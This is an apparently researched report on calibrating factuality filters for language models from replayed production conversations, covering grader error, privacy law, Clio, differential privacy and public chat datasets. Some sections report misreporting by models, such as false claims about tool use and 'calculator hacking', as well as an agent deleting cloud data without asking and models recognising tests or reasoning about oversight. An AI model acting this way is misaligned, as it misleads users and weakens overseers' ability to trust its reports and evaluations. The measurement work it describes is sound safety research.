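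Rare failures need much larger samples. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1−p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer that finds no failures in 1,000 cases can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, roughly three times the minimum of 999 for a conformal guarantee at the same level.

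Even OpenAI's sample is too small for very rare events. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding a new type of failure is harder still. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They calculated that it could rule out, with 95% confidence, only new types that occurred more than about once in 35,000 responses.

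### Regenerating the answers

The developer can label the stored answer if the model and its settings have not changed since the conversation and the log holds the answer from before any filtering. After a model update, the developer has to generate new answers.

Deployment Simulation deletes everything after a user's message in a conversation and has the new model write the next response. The earlier responses still come from the old model, so the context isn't quite what the new model will see after release. For example, a user's third message may complain about a mistake that the new model wouldn't have made. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments.

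The settings also have to match those used in deployment. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings because the vast majority of usage is at those settings. For calibration, replaying each conversation at its user's setting would be better, since traffic at other settings can have a different error rate, even if it is a small share of the total.

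Removing personal details from the log can also alter the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a rise in the rate of fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that its de-identification software had caused some false positives. This could happen if, for example, a response refers to a name the software has replaced.

Tool results are the hardest part to reproduce. A web search today returns different pages from one in March, and a calendar or a folder of code may have changed since the conversation. If the model gets worse search results in replay than in live use, the calibration set will contain too many errors and the threshold will be too strict. If the replay leaves out failed searches and broken connections, the threshold will probably be too lax.

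### How well replay predicted real use

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 types of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about having used a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final response of each conversation in both the replays and real traffic after release, so the two rates are based on the same labelling standard.

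Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. A behaviour with a forecast of 10 per 100,000 responses might in fact occur 15 times, or between six and seven times. Some individual forecasts were much worse, as these examples per 100,000 responses show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tool use or results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
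| Complying with requests about violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but presents the result as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. For disallowed content whose actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for the hard benchmark prompts. But for GPT-5.4 as a whole, replay did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Replay helped mainly where behaviour had changed, beating the no-change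 assumption in 8 of 11 such cases.

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the researchers registered some of them after the model's release. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team also corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. One correction strengthened the hard-prompt baseline, and the researchers say their final comparison with that baseline should not count as confirmatory.

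To find the source of the errors, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. The model and users were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay itself. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and with a perfect replay the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI attributes these differences mainly to a mismatch between its replay software and the production system, which it says it has since fixed. A similar check for GPT-5.6, using GPT-5.5's traffic, found median errors of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deceptive and similar behaviour. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the pipeline too much since making them.

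These numbers are discouraging for anyone who wants to calibrate a filter. If live errors were 1.5 times as common as replayed ones, a filter calibrated on replayed responses with a 10% target would fail on 15% of live responses, and the conformal calculation would not reveal the excess. The factor may well be smaller for ordinary factual errors, which are far more common than anything in the table. A developer can measure it by replaying the current model on its own recent conversations and comparing the results with the stored responses, as Williams and colleagues did.

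### Whether the model can tell

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then answer differently. Calibrating on logs rather than benchmarks reduces this risk, an advantage the theory doesn't cover. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional evaluations, including a public set of maths problems. Judging by its reasoning, it recognised most of the tests by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

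The study separately measured how often the model reasoned about graders or oversight while it worked. It did so in 0.12% of production conversations, 0.08% of replays, 1.5% of maths problems and 62% of a set of tests for scheming. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test question, a threshold calibrated on test questions will be too lax for user traffic. The study doesn't measure whether models make fewer factual errors when they recognise a test.

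Replay may be less convincing to newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on replayed internal coding tasks, the model's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because the original traffic came from several models, OpenAI doesn't treat the gap between it and the replay as a clean measure of how realistic the replay was.

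### Replaying coding agents

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each call can depend on files that an earlier call changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

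The experiment used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Later simulations with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge were somewhat less convincing, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

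OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. With only 34 flags, sampling error alone makes Astra's rate uncertain by about a third in either direction. The sample also includes only tasks whose conversation and files OpenAI could recover, and OpenAI warns against treating the results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. A calibration set of agent tasks would also be limited to tasks that could be recovered.

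### Labels and grader error

In the production-like tests for OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a typical response from GPT-5's reasoning model contained seven or eight factual claims, so checking 1,000 responses by hand would mean checking about 7,500 claims. OpenAI instead checked claims using a language model with web access. When people independently judged the claims this grader had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

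This level of agreement is close to what Chen and colleagues found on biographies, but it is hard to interpret. The grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as wrong. If people disagreed with it on 25% of a random sample, they must have rejected at least 12% of the claims it had accepted. Either the grader missed many errors, the people rejected many true claims, or the check included an unusually large share of doubtful claims. The last explanation fits best with OpenAI's view that the grader is the better judge, but if it is correct, the 75% is weak evidence about accuracy on typical claims.

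Grader errors affect the bound in a simple way. A filtered response can contain a falsehood either because the grader would flag it, which the calibration limits to α, or because the grader would wrongly pass it. If β is the share of filtered responses that are false but get a pass, then

true error rate ≤ α + β.

With α = 10% and β = 4%, as many as 14% of responses could contain a falsehood. False alarms make the filter delete more than it needs to, but the 14% limit still holds.

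To estimate β, the developer can have people recheck a random sample of filtered responses that the grader passed. If they find no falsehoods in 100 responses, β could still be as high as about 3% by the 3/n rule, so the developer would have to calibrate at 7% to support a 10% claim. The sample has to come from filtered responses because the filter keeps claims that the scorer rates highly, and a false claim that gets a high score may also pass the grader.

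Some sampled responses will be impossible to label. Dropping them would skew the set toward easily marked questions, the same bias that makes benchmarks unrepresentative. If annotators can't judge 8% of cases and the filter errs on 10% of the rest, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.2% to 17.2%. A developer that drops such cases should publish how many there were so readers can work out the range.

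### Factual errors on production-like prompts

The GPT-5 card also reports error rates before any factuality filter is applied. In August 2025, OpenAI tested models with browsing on, using prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. It found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% from its predecessor, o3. The rates were 11.6% for the faster gpt-5-main and 20.6% for GPT-4o. These models are now more than a year old, so the figures are useful mainly as examples.

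On average over that traffic, a developer who wanted no more than 10% of responses to contain a major error would not have needed a filter for gpt-5-thinking. But the Mohri and Hashimoto filter counts any false claim as a failure, and 4.5% of this model's claims contained a major or minor error. If those errors had occurred independently, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share was likely lower. Still, whether a developer needs the filter could depend on whether minor errors count.

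OpenAI still measured factual errors on production-like prompts for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It said that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. The news site Aigazine reports major error rates from the GPT-5.2 system card of 5.8% for GPT-5.2 and 7.3% for GPT-5. If the GPT-5 figure is correct, its difference from the original 4.8% suggests that the prompts or the grader changed, in which case rates from different cards are not comparable.

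The cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra report hallucinations on a different sample of conversations, which users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI says in the Astra card that the absolute rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production, so they can't be used as the current error rate in ordinary use. They are useful for comparing models. For example, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response.

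Deployment Simulation doesn't fill this gap. Its category of fabricated facts covers only cases in which the model's reasoning indicates that a statement is untrue, which happened in about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's responses. A wrong date would not count if the reasoning didn't indicate that it was wrong. To support a factuality bound, the developer would have to replay the conversations and use a grader that checks every claim.

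### Threshold and renewal

Once the developer has labels and weights, it finds each response's safe threshold and applies the weighted rule, which takes almost no extra time. The resulting guarantee covers replayed conversations. It extends to live ones only if the sampling frame, the period and the replay were all adequate.

The filter also changes later traffic. If it deletes the dosage from an answer about a medicine, the user may ask for it directly, which users rarely did in the old log. This change won't appear in a log from before launch, so the first renewal should probably come within weeks of launch. In their study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured real rates from 7 to 21 days after release, and a similar period would suit a first check.

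The developer should renew the calibration set again after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its default settings, and by a fixed date even if nothing seems to have changed. Between renewals, the developer can label a small random sample of filtered responses. With 200 responses and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate would vary by about 2 percentage points by chance, so a rise to 16% would stand out but a rise to 12% could easily go unnoticed.

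## Privacy and consent limits on using real conversations

A developer can calibrate on logged user conversations only if it has kept them and is allowed to use them. Some users refuse permission, and some conversations are never logged. Sampling more of the remaining conversations gives no information about the missing ones.

### Who is missing from the logs

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. An opt-out applies to new conversations. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history. It trains on data from ChatGPT Team, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, through which other software calls the models, only if the customer opts in.

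These rules cover training, and it is debatable whether setting a filter's threshold counts as training, since it produces one number and leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI's researchers have still applied similar limits to their own studies. Williams and colleagues excluded opted-out users, business customers and Temporary Chats. Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned accounts and logged-out users, who they note were a minority of all users.

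Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the model's provider stores nothing. *Security*, from the company behind the Cursor code editor, lists such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. When a programmer's request in Cursor goes to one of their models, the provider therefore has no stored conversation to sample later.

Companies rarely publish the share of users who opt out. Cursor says more than 50% of its users have "privacy mode" on, but this is a poor guide to opt-out rates for chat assistants. The figure counts users rather than requests, and it includes employees for whom the mode was on by default. It is also old, since Willison (2025) quoted it in May 2025, and another version of Cursor's page omits it.

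The share of conversations a company can use also depends on how it asks for consent. Anthropic used to train on Claude conversations only if users switched the setting on. In September 2025 it began using them unless users switched it off, as Wheeler (2025) describes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. A change like this can suddenly alter the sampling frame even if users keep asking the same questions. Stanford (2025) reports that six leading US developers train their models on users' inputs, and that some of them offer no opt-out.

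People who opt out don't necessarily have more sensitive conversations. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), many participants wanted to opt out of ChatGPT training even though they weren't worried about what they had shared. Others stayed in because opting out through the settings would have meant losing their chat history, and the form that let users keep it was behind a link in a help article. The opted-out group at that time probably included many people who were just good at finding settings.

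### What the missing traffic costs

Suppose a share m of traffic can't be sampled, and the filter's error rate on the rest is at most α. If the developer assumes nothing about the missing part, every response in it could be wrong, so

overall error ≤ (1−m)α + m.

If 30% of traffic is excluded from sampling (m = 0.3) and the filter fails on at most 5% of the sampled traffic (α = 0.05), the upper limit on its overall failure rate is 0.7 × 5% + 30% = 33.5%. A stricter filter barely helps, because the limit would still be 30% even if the filter never failed on the sampled traffic. The developer can usually measure m by counting requests, without storing their content.

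Nobody expects every unsampled response to be wrong. A milder assumption is that the error rate in the missing traffic is at most k times α, which gives a limit of α(1 + m(k−1)). The table shows how much the limit depends on such assumptions, with m = 0.3 and α = 0.05 throughout:

| What the developer assumes or knows about the missing 30% | Limit on the overall error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.5% |
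| Its error rate is at most five times α | 11% |
| Its error rate is at most twice α | 6.5% |
| Its error rate is also at most α | 5% |
| A random sample of 100 responses contains 8 failures | 7.7% |
| The same sample, but only a fifth of the missing traffic could enter it | 28.3% |

The last two rows use evidence instead of assumptions. If 8 of 100 randomly chosen responses fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 14%, which puts the overall rate below about 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 14% = 7.7%. If the developer could get those 100 labels, they would remove most of the uncertainty.

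The developer can ask people who opted out for permission to check a single conversation, perhaps for a payment. But if those who agree account for only a fifth of the missing traffic, the sample represents 6% of all traffic and the other 24% is still unknown. The limit is 3.5% + 0.8% + 24% = 28.3%. To lower it further, the developer has to assume that people who agree resemble people who refuse.

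A developer could also compare errors in conversations that users had before opting out with errors in the conversations of people who never opted out. At OpenAI, an opt-out applies to new conversations, so earlier ones may still be available. The comparison misses anyone who opted out on the first day, and it would mislead if people opt out just before they start asking about something private. People who opted out are also the most likely to object to the comparison.

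Business traffic is easier to check, because a customer can label its own sample and report only the number of failures. The developer can also exclude business products from the guarantee, which lowers m but leaves those customers without a bound.

### What European law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs whether a company may reuse a conversation it can link to a person, regardless of the company's own policy. Article 5 requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids reuse that is incompatible with them. To judge compatibility under Article 6(4), the company has to consider how closely the new purpose is related to the old one, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Measuring how often a service gives false answers is fairly closely related to providing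 the service, and probably more closely than training a new model is.

The GDPR also treats statistical purposes as compatible with the purpose the data was originally collected for, if there are suitable safeguards. Its recitals describe a statistical result as aggregate data that nobody uses for decisions about a particular person. A threshold computed from 1,000 conversations seems to fit this description, but a grader or an annotator has to process each conversation in full to produce it.

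Data minimization, also in Article 5, limits the developer to the data it needs for the purpose. After labelling, the calibration formula uses only one safe threshold and one weight per response, so the developer could delete the text at once. After the next model update, however, it would have no prompts for generating new answers and would have to draw and label another sample.

The hardest rule to satisfy is Article 9 of the GDPR, which bans processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some other subjects unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is an exception, but a company's "legitimate interests", which companies often rely on for product improvement, is not. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at collection, a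 single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Chat logs seem to be a clear example of such a set.

A developer could try to remove health conversations before sampling, but then the calibration set would lack the questions where false answers may do the most harm. Consent doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a woman who asks about her father's dementia can't consent on his behalf.

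Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but logs without names are not anonymous to a developer that can still trace them to accounts. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that such data might not be personal for a recipient with no means of identifying anyone. The ruling could therefore make the logs easier to use for an outside evaluator than for the developer.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that legitimate interests could expressly cover developing and operating AI. The proposal would also add an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI dataset despite efforts to remove them. Both changes need approval from the European Parliament and the Council, and the existing exceptions apply until the changes take effect.

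### Chat logs in the New York Times litigation

A developer may not control what happens to its logs if a court intervenes. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright claims. The order covered deleted conversations and Temporary Chats, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to retain the logs it had already saved. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access these logs, so the order made the stored record more complete without adding to the conversations available for calibration sets.

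In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified consumer conversations, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Both judges considered users' privacy but found that the limited sample, the de-identification and a court order restricting access protected it enough.

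This is about as good a sample of past consumer use as an outside evaluator could get, but the protective order restricts its use to the lawsuit. The case also gives developers a reason to store as little calibration text as possible, since opponents in a later lawsuit could demand that text too. Developers can't delete the text once a court has ordered them to preserve it.

### What removing names does to a factual question

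De-identification protects users but damages the questions that are most needed to calibrate a factuality filter. If software replaces the name in "When did Maria Keller leave the city council?", the model can't answer. It may say it doesn't know whom the user means, which counts as a success because the response contains no false claim, or it may invent a date, which counts as a failure. Neither result shows how the model handles the real question, so the calibrated threshold could be too lax or too strict.

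Keeping the names of public figures would help, but the software has to distinguish them from private individuals. It will recognise a film star more reliably than a local councillor, so the calibration set will again favour people with Wikipedia pages. Substituting another real name preserves the grammar but changes how difficult the prompt is.

It is better to generate and grade the answer from the original text inside a secure system and release only the safe threshold. OpenAI's usage statistics come from a related but more cautious process. According to *Download data and methodology*, one model removes personal details, another sorts the messages into categories, and researchers see no message text. To check the classifier, OpenAI compared its labels with human judgments on WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their conversations. A developer that checked a factuality grader this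 way would have to assume that the grader misses errors as often in private conversations as in public ones.

### Aggregate counts from Clio

Anthropic's Clio measures how common different uses of a model are without showing analysts the conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries. A model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

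Clio correctly sorted 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics into 20 categories. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, its final output contained no groups with private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49 at 2024 prices.

A developer could use such counts to reweight a labelled set, because they show each kind of prompt's share of traffic. But the counts don't include labels, and conversations on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty. The size rule also removes rare kinds of request. With a minimum of 50 conversations, an example given in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), any kind that makes up less than 0.05% of a 100,000-conversation sample is left out. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't identify rare behaviour. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the size rule and restricts access to a few staff.

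Clio also offers no mathematical privacy guarantee. Its developers say such guarantees are difficult to apply to free-text descriptions, so they rely on tests. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from Clio's output. An audit of ordinary conversations is weak evidence of what a deliberate attack could find.

### Differentially private thresholds

Even a single threshold can reveal something about a person, because the ordinary method uses the exact safe threshold of one calibration case. Someone who knew all the other cases might work out whether a particular conversation was in the set. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding randomness. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one case can't make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely. This factor is 2.7 for ε = 1 and almost 3,000 for ε = 8, so a smaller ε protects people better.

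Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Private Prediction Sets*, applied this to conformal prediction. Their method divides the range of scores into bins and treats each bin edge as a possible threshold. For a desired quantile q, each edge gets a penalty equal to the larger of

(cases below the edge) / q and (cases above the edge) / (1−q).

The penalty is lowest near the desired quantile. The method then picks an edge at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × penalty/2), so it usually picks one close to that quantile.

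A random threshold will sometimes be too low. To keep the guarantee, the method aims for a higher quantile than usual:

q = (n+1)(1−α) / (n(1−γα)) + (2/(εn)) × ln(b/(γα)),

where b is the number of bins and γ is the part of the error allowance set aside for an unlucky draw. (The theorem as printed requires α to be between 0.5 and 1, presumably a slip, since the experiments use α = 0.1.)

The same calculation works for a claim filter if its safe thresholds serve as the scores. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1, ε = 1, 1,000 bins and γ = 0.02, the target is about the 929th smallest safe threshold instead of the 901st. The filter then fails on roughly 71 calibration cases instead of 99, but it deletes more text. With only 100 cases, the formula gives a quantile above 1, so the filter's threshold must be at least as high as every safe threshold in the set, and the filter may delete almost everything.

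In published experiments with 5,000 calibration images and ε = 8, private calibration made the answer sets only very slightly larger, whereas training the model privately cut its accuracy from 73% to 67%. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that private training causes most of the loss in performance. This is probably true for a large service that can label thousands of responses, but less likely for one that can label only a few hundred.

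Later methods try to reduce the drawbacks of privacy protection. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (Romanus and Molinari, 2025) uses a randomised binary search to find the threshold and reports smaller answer sets. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses all the data both to fit the model and to compute scores, which is less useful to a developer whose model is already trained.

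The differential privacy guarantee protects one case, so a person who contributed ten conversations gets much weaker protection. Sampling one response per user avoids this. Differential privacy also limits only what the published threshold reveals. A person or an automated system still has to read and label the conversations, so differential privacy does not replace consent.

### Labels that stay with the customer

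Federated conformal prediction lets several organisations, such as banks or hospitals, calibrate a shared threshold without pooling their data. Each organisation labels its own conversations and computes their scores. The organisations then either send the developer compressed summaries of their scores or combine the scores cryptographically so that the developer sees only totals. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) notes that even individual scores may be too private to share.

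*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets the threshold for N cases from K organisations at the ⌈(1−α)(N+K)⌉-th smallest score (though it prints "largest"). At α = 0.1, ten hospitals with 100 cases each would use the 909th smallest of 1,000 scores, while a pooled set would use the 901st. The compression may add a small error.

The guarantee is only slightly less strict, but it depends on where the labels come from. *FedCF* (2025) requires a new case to come from each organisation with probability proportional to its number of calibration cases plus one. If one hospital supplies 900 of 1,000 labels but only a tenth of the traffic, the threshold mostly reflects that hospital. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) lets the developer specify the mix of organisations and provides guarantees for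 overlapping groups. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) handles cases where the possible answers occur at different rates in different organisations.

Under federated calibration, the developer also cannot check the labels. Hospitals may disagree, for example, about whether an outdated dose counts as false. A customer annoyed by deleted text could report falsely low safe thresholds to make the filter laxer, which is the kind of problem that "Byzantine-robust" methods try to limit. Federated calibration seems best suited to business customers with zero-retention agreements, because they have the staff and a reason to label responses, whereas few individuals would fact-check their own conversations for a developer.

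### Who donates conversations

Outside evaluators usually have no private logs, so they rely on conversations that people have agreed to publish. WildChat offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and asked users for explicit consent to release the anonymised transcripts. This attracted people who knew the site and wanted free access. These users also knew that strangers might read what they typed, which probably kept many employment contracts and medical letters out of the dataset.

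It is hard to tell how many people WildChat represents. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) identifies users of the 4.8-million-conversation version by scrambled IP addresses. After it removed likely shared networks, 2.5 million conversations remained from 1.8 million addresses, or fewer than 1.4 per address. One person can have several addresses, so a developer can't reliably limit the sample to one response per person. The paper also found many templated prompts for tasks such as translation, which resemble a program's output more than a person's chat messages.

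LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 from the public demo of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena. In the Arena, visitors can put the same prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, which encourages trick questions. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, they found that explicit tests of models' abilities were more common in LMSYS-Chat-1M and that WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts. Coding was common in both datasets and in Claude's traffic.

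Researchers can also pay people for conversations they have already had. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and offered $5 for their conversation histories. The collection has more than 125,000 conversations, many of which people presumably wrote without expecting a researcher to read them. But each participant needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users, and a sample of 300 people will miss many uncommon jobs and problems.

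### Whether WildChat predicts private traffic

OpenAI has tested how well public logs can substitute for its own. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write new final responses for about 100,000 random WildChat conversations. A GPT-5 Thinking judge checked these responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the rates with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more production conversations per model. Williams and colleagues report a narrower version of the test with three models in their work on Deployment Simulation.

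| Result | Williams and colleagues, three models | Sheahan and Carroll, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Size of errors with WildChat | Average factor of 2.44 | 95% of predictions within a factor of about 11 |
| Comparison with OpenAI's own logs | Average factor of 1.75 | WildChat errors 1.86 times as large |
| Average error for misaligned actions, judge sees the model's reasoning | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 3.6 |
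| The same, judge doesn't see the reasoning | Factor of 3.1 | Factor of 4.0 |
| Comparing models | Right about the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 within a category |

WildChat predicted misbehaviour rates better than its age and recruitment would suggest. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and the predictions broadly separated common misbehaviours from rare ones (a correlation of 0.65). GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in replayed conversations at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations came from older models.

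Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times as large in six categories they associate with agents and tool use as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 unless the two figures use different measures. They attribute the larger errors to WildChat's conversations, which are short and mostly don't involve tools. About 67% of their sample had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

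Those six categories include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, the two closest to what a factuality filter is meant to prevent. The judge's errors on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without access to the model's reasoning, which outside evaluators usually don't have. The test gives some support for using WildChat for disallowed content in ordinary chat, but very little for using it to calibrate a factuality filter.

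A conformal bound also needs more accuracy than a ranking does. If a filter were calibrated on WildChat to fail 10% of the time, and that rate were off by a factor of 2.44 in either direction, the true rate could be as low as 4% or as high as 24%. Ordinary factual errors may be easier to predict, but this would have to be measured. WildChat+, the factual test set made from these logs, doesn't settle the question because it wasn't compared with private traffic.

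For models from other companies, Sheahan and Carroll could compare WildChat only with another test. They ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 prompts and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations, and the two tests ranked those models' behavior almost identically (a correlation of 0.97). But this agreement provides no error rate for Claude or Gemini in real use.

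An outside evaluator therefore needs the developer's help. The evaluator could publish a filter calibrated on public conversations, and the developer could run it on a random sample of private traffic and release only the failure rate, with noise added if necessary. Sheahan and Carroll also call on AI companies to validate public datasets against private ones. The comparison would still cover only the traffic the developer is allowed to sample. Williams and colleagues ran a version of this test with the same limit, so their results can't show whether WildChat resembles the conversations missing from OpenAI's sample.

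## Whether an operational domain can be stated for open-ended use

A log records what users asked last month, but a developer who publishes an error rate wants it to hold next month too, so the developer must state which uses the rate covers. Engineers who build self-driving cars and aircraft do this with an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which they expect a system to work safely.

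A car's operational conditions may include road type, weather and time of day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that the description of these conditions has two parts. One lists the parameters, such as the car's speed, and their permitted ranges. The other records how the parameters limit each other, as when a car's speed determines its tightest possible turn. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a similar definition for any system that contains AI.

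Engineers derive test scenarios from the domain. A scenario for driving on a rainy night, for example, sets the time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and the rainfall above zero. Outside the domain, the system must respond safely, for instance by handing control back to the driver. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that the system must therefore detect whether it is inside its domain.

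### Edges and frequencies

An operational domain specifies which conditions are included, but not how often each occurs. Engineers can often do without frequencies because they require safe behaviour in every listed condition. A car's brakes have to work in the rain whether it rains on five days a year or two hundred. A conformal bound is an average over conditions, so it also depends on how often each one occurs.

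If a medicines assistant's filter fails on 2% of questions about standard doses and 20% of questions about drug interactions, its overall error rate is 3.8% when nine-tenths of the questions are about doses and 11% when half are, even though every question is inside the domain in both cases.

Christensen and colleagues deliberately ignore frequency when defining the shape of their domain. They merge duplicate records of flight states before building it, so a state recorded once counts as much as one recorded ten thousand times. This is sensible for finding the domain's edges, but a developer who calibrated a filter on the merged records would give rare states far too much weight.

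Specifying only the boundaries of the domain is enough if a group-wise method keeps the filter within its target for each kind of prompt in the domain, but the developer then has to list every kind in advance.

### No specification to test against

Some critics argue that a general-purpose assistant can't have an operational domain because nobody has specified what it is for. Testers can check whether a ladder rated for 150 kg holds that weight, and buyers know from the rating not to put 300 kg on it. A language model has no such rating, so testing that finds no problems doesn't show that it meets any requirement.

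The EU AI Act contains a similar contrast. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires test data to be sufficiently representative in view of that purpose. But the Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. The provider must document the model's intended tasks, but an accurate entry could be "answering questions, writing and coding", which is too broad to determine how to draw a sample.

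Many safety engineers share the concern. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues write in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that general-purpose models rarely come with a specified context, which conflicts with the long-established principle that safety depends on context. Bloomfield and Rushby say the practical difficulty is listing hazards. Engineers can work out what might go wrong with a single-function system from its function and surroundings, but for a general language model they would have to consider every function anyone might use it for.

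The critics overstate their case on factual errors. A response can fail the requirement "no false claims", and a lawyer can recognise an invented court ruling without a specification of the whole assistant. However, the developer lacks a specification of the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby consider Anthropic's published "constitution" for Claude as a possible general contract for an AI system, but the version they describe sets out principles for choosing responses and does not limit what people may ask.

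Some safety claims don't depend on frequencies. One case of a model helping someone build a biological weapon would refute the claim that it can't. But a single false answer doesn't refute a claimed error rate of 5%, so anyone testing that claim has to know which answers the rate covers.
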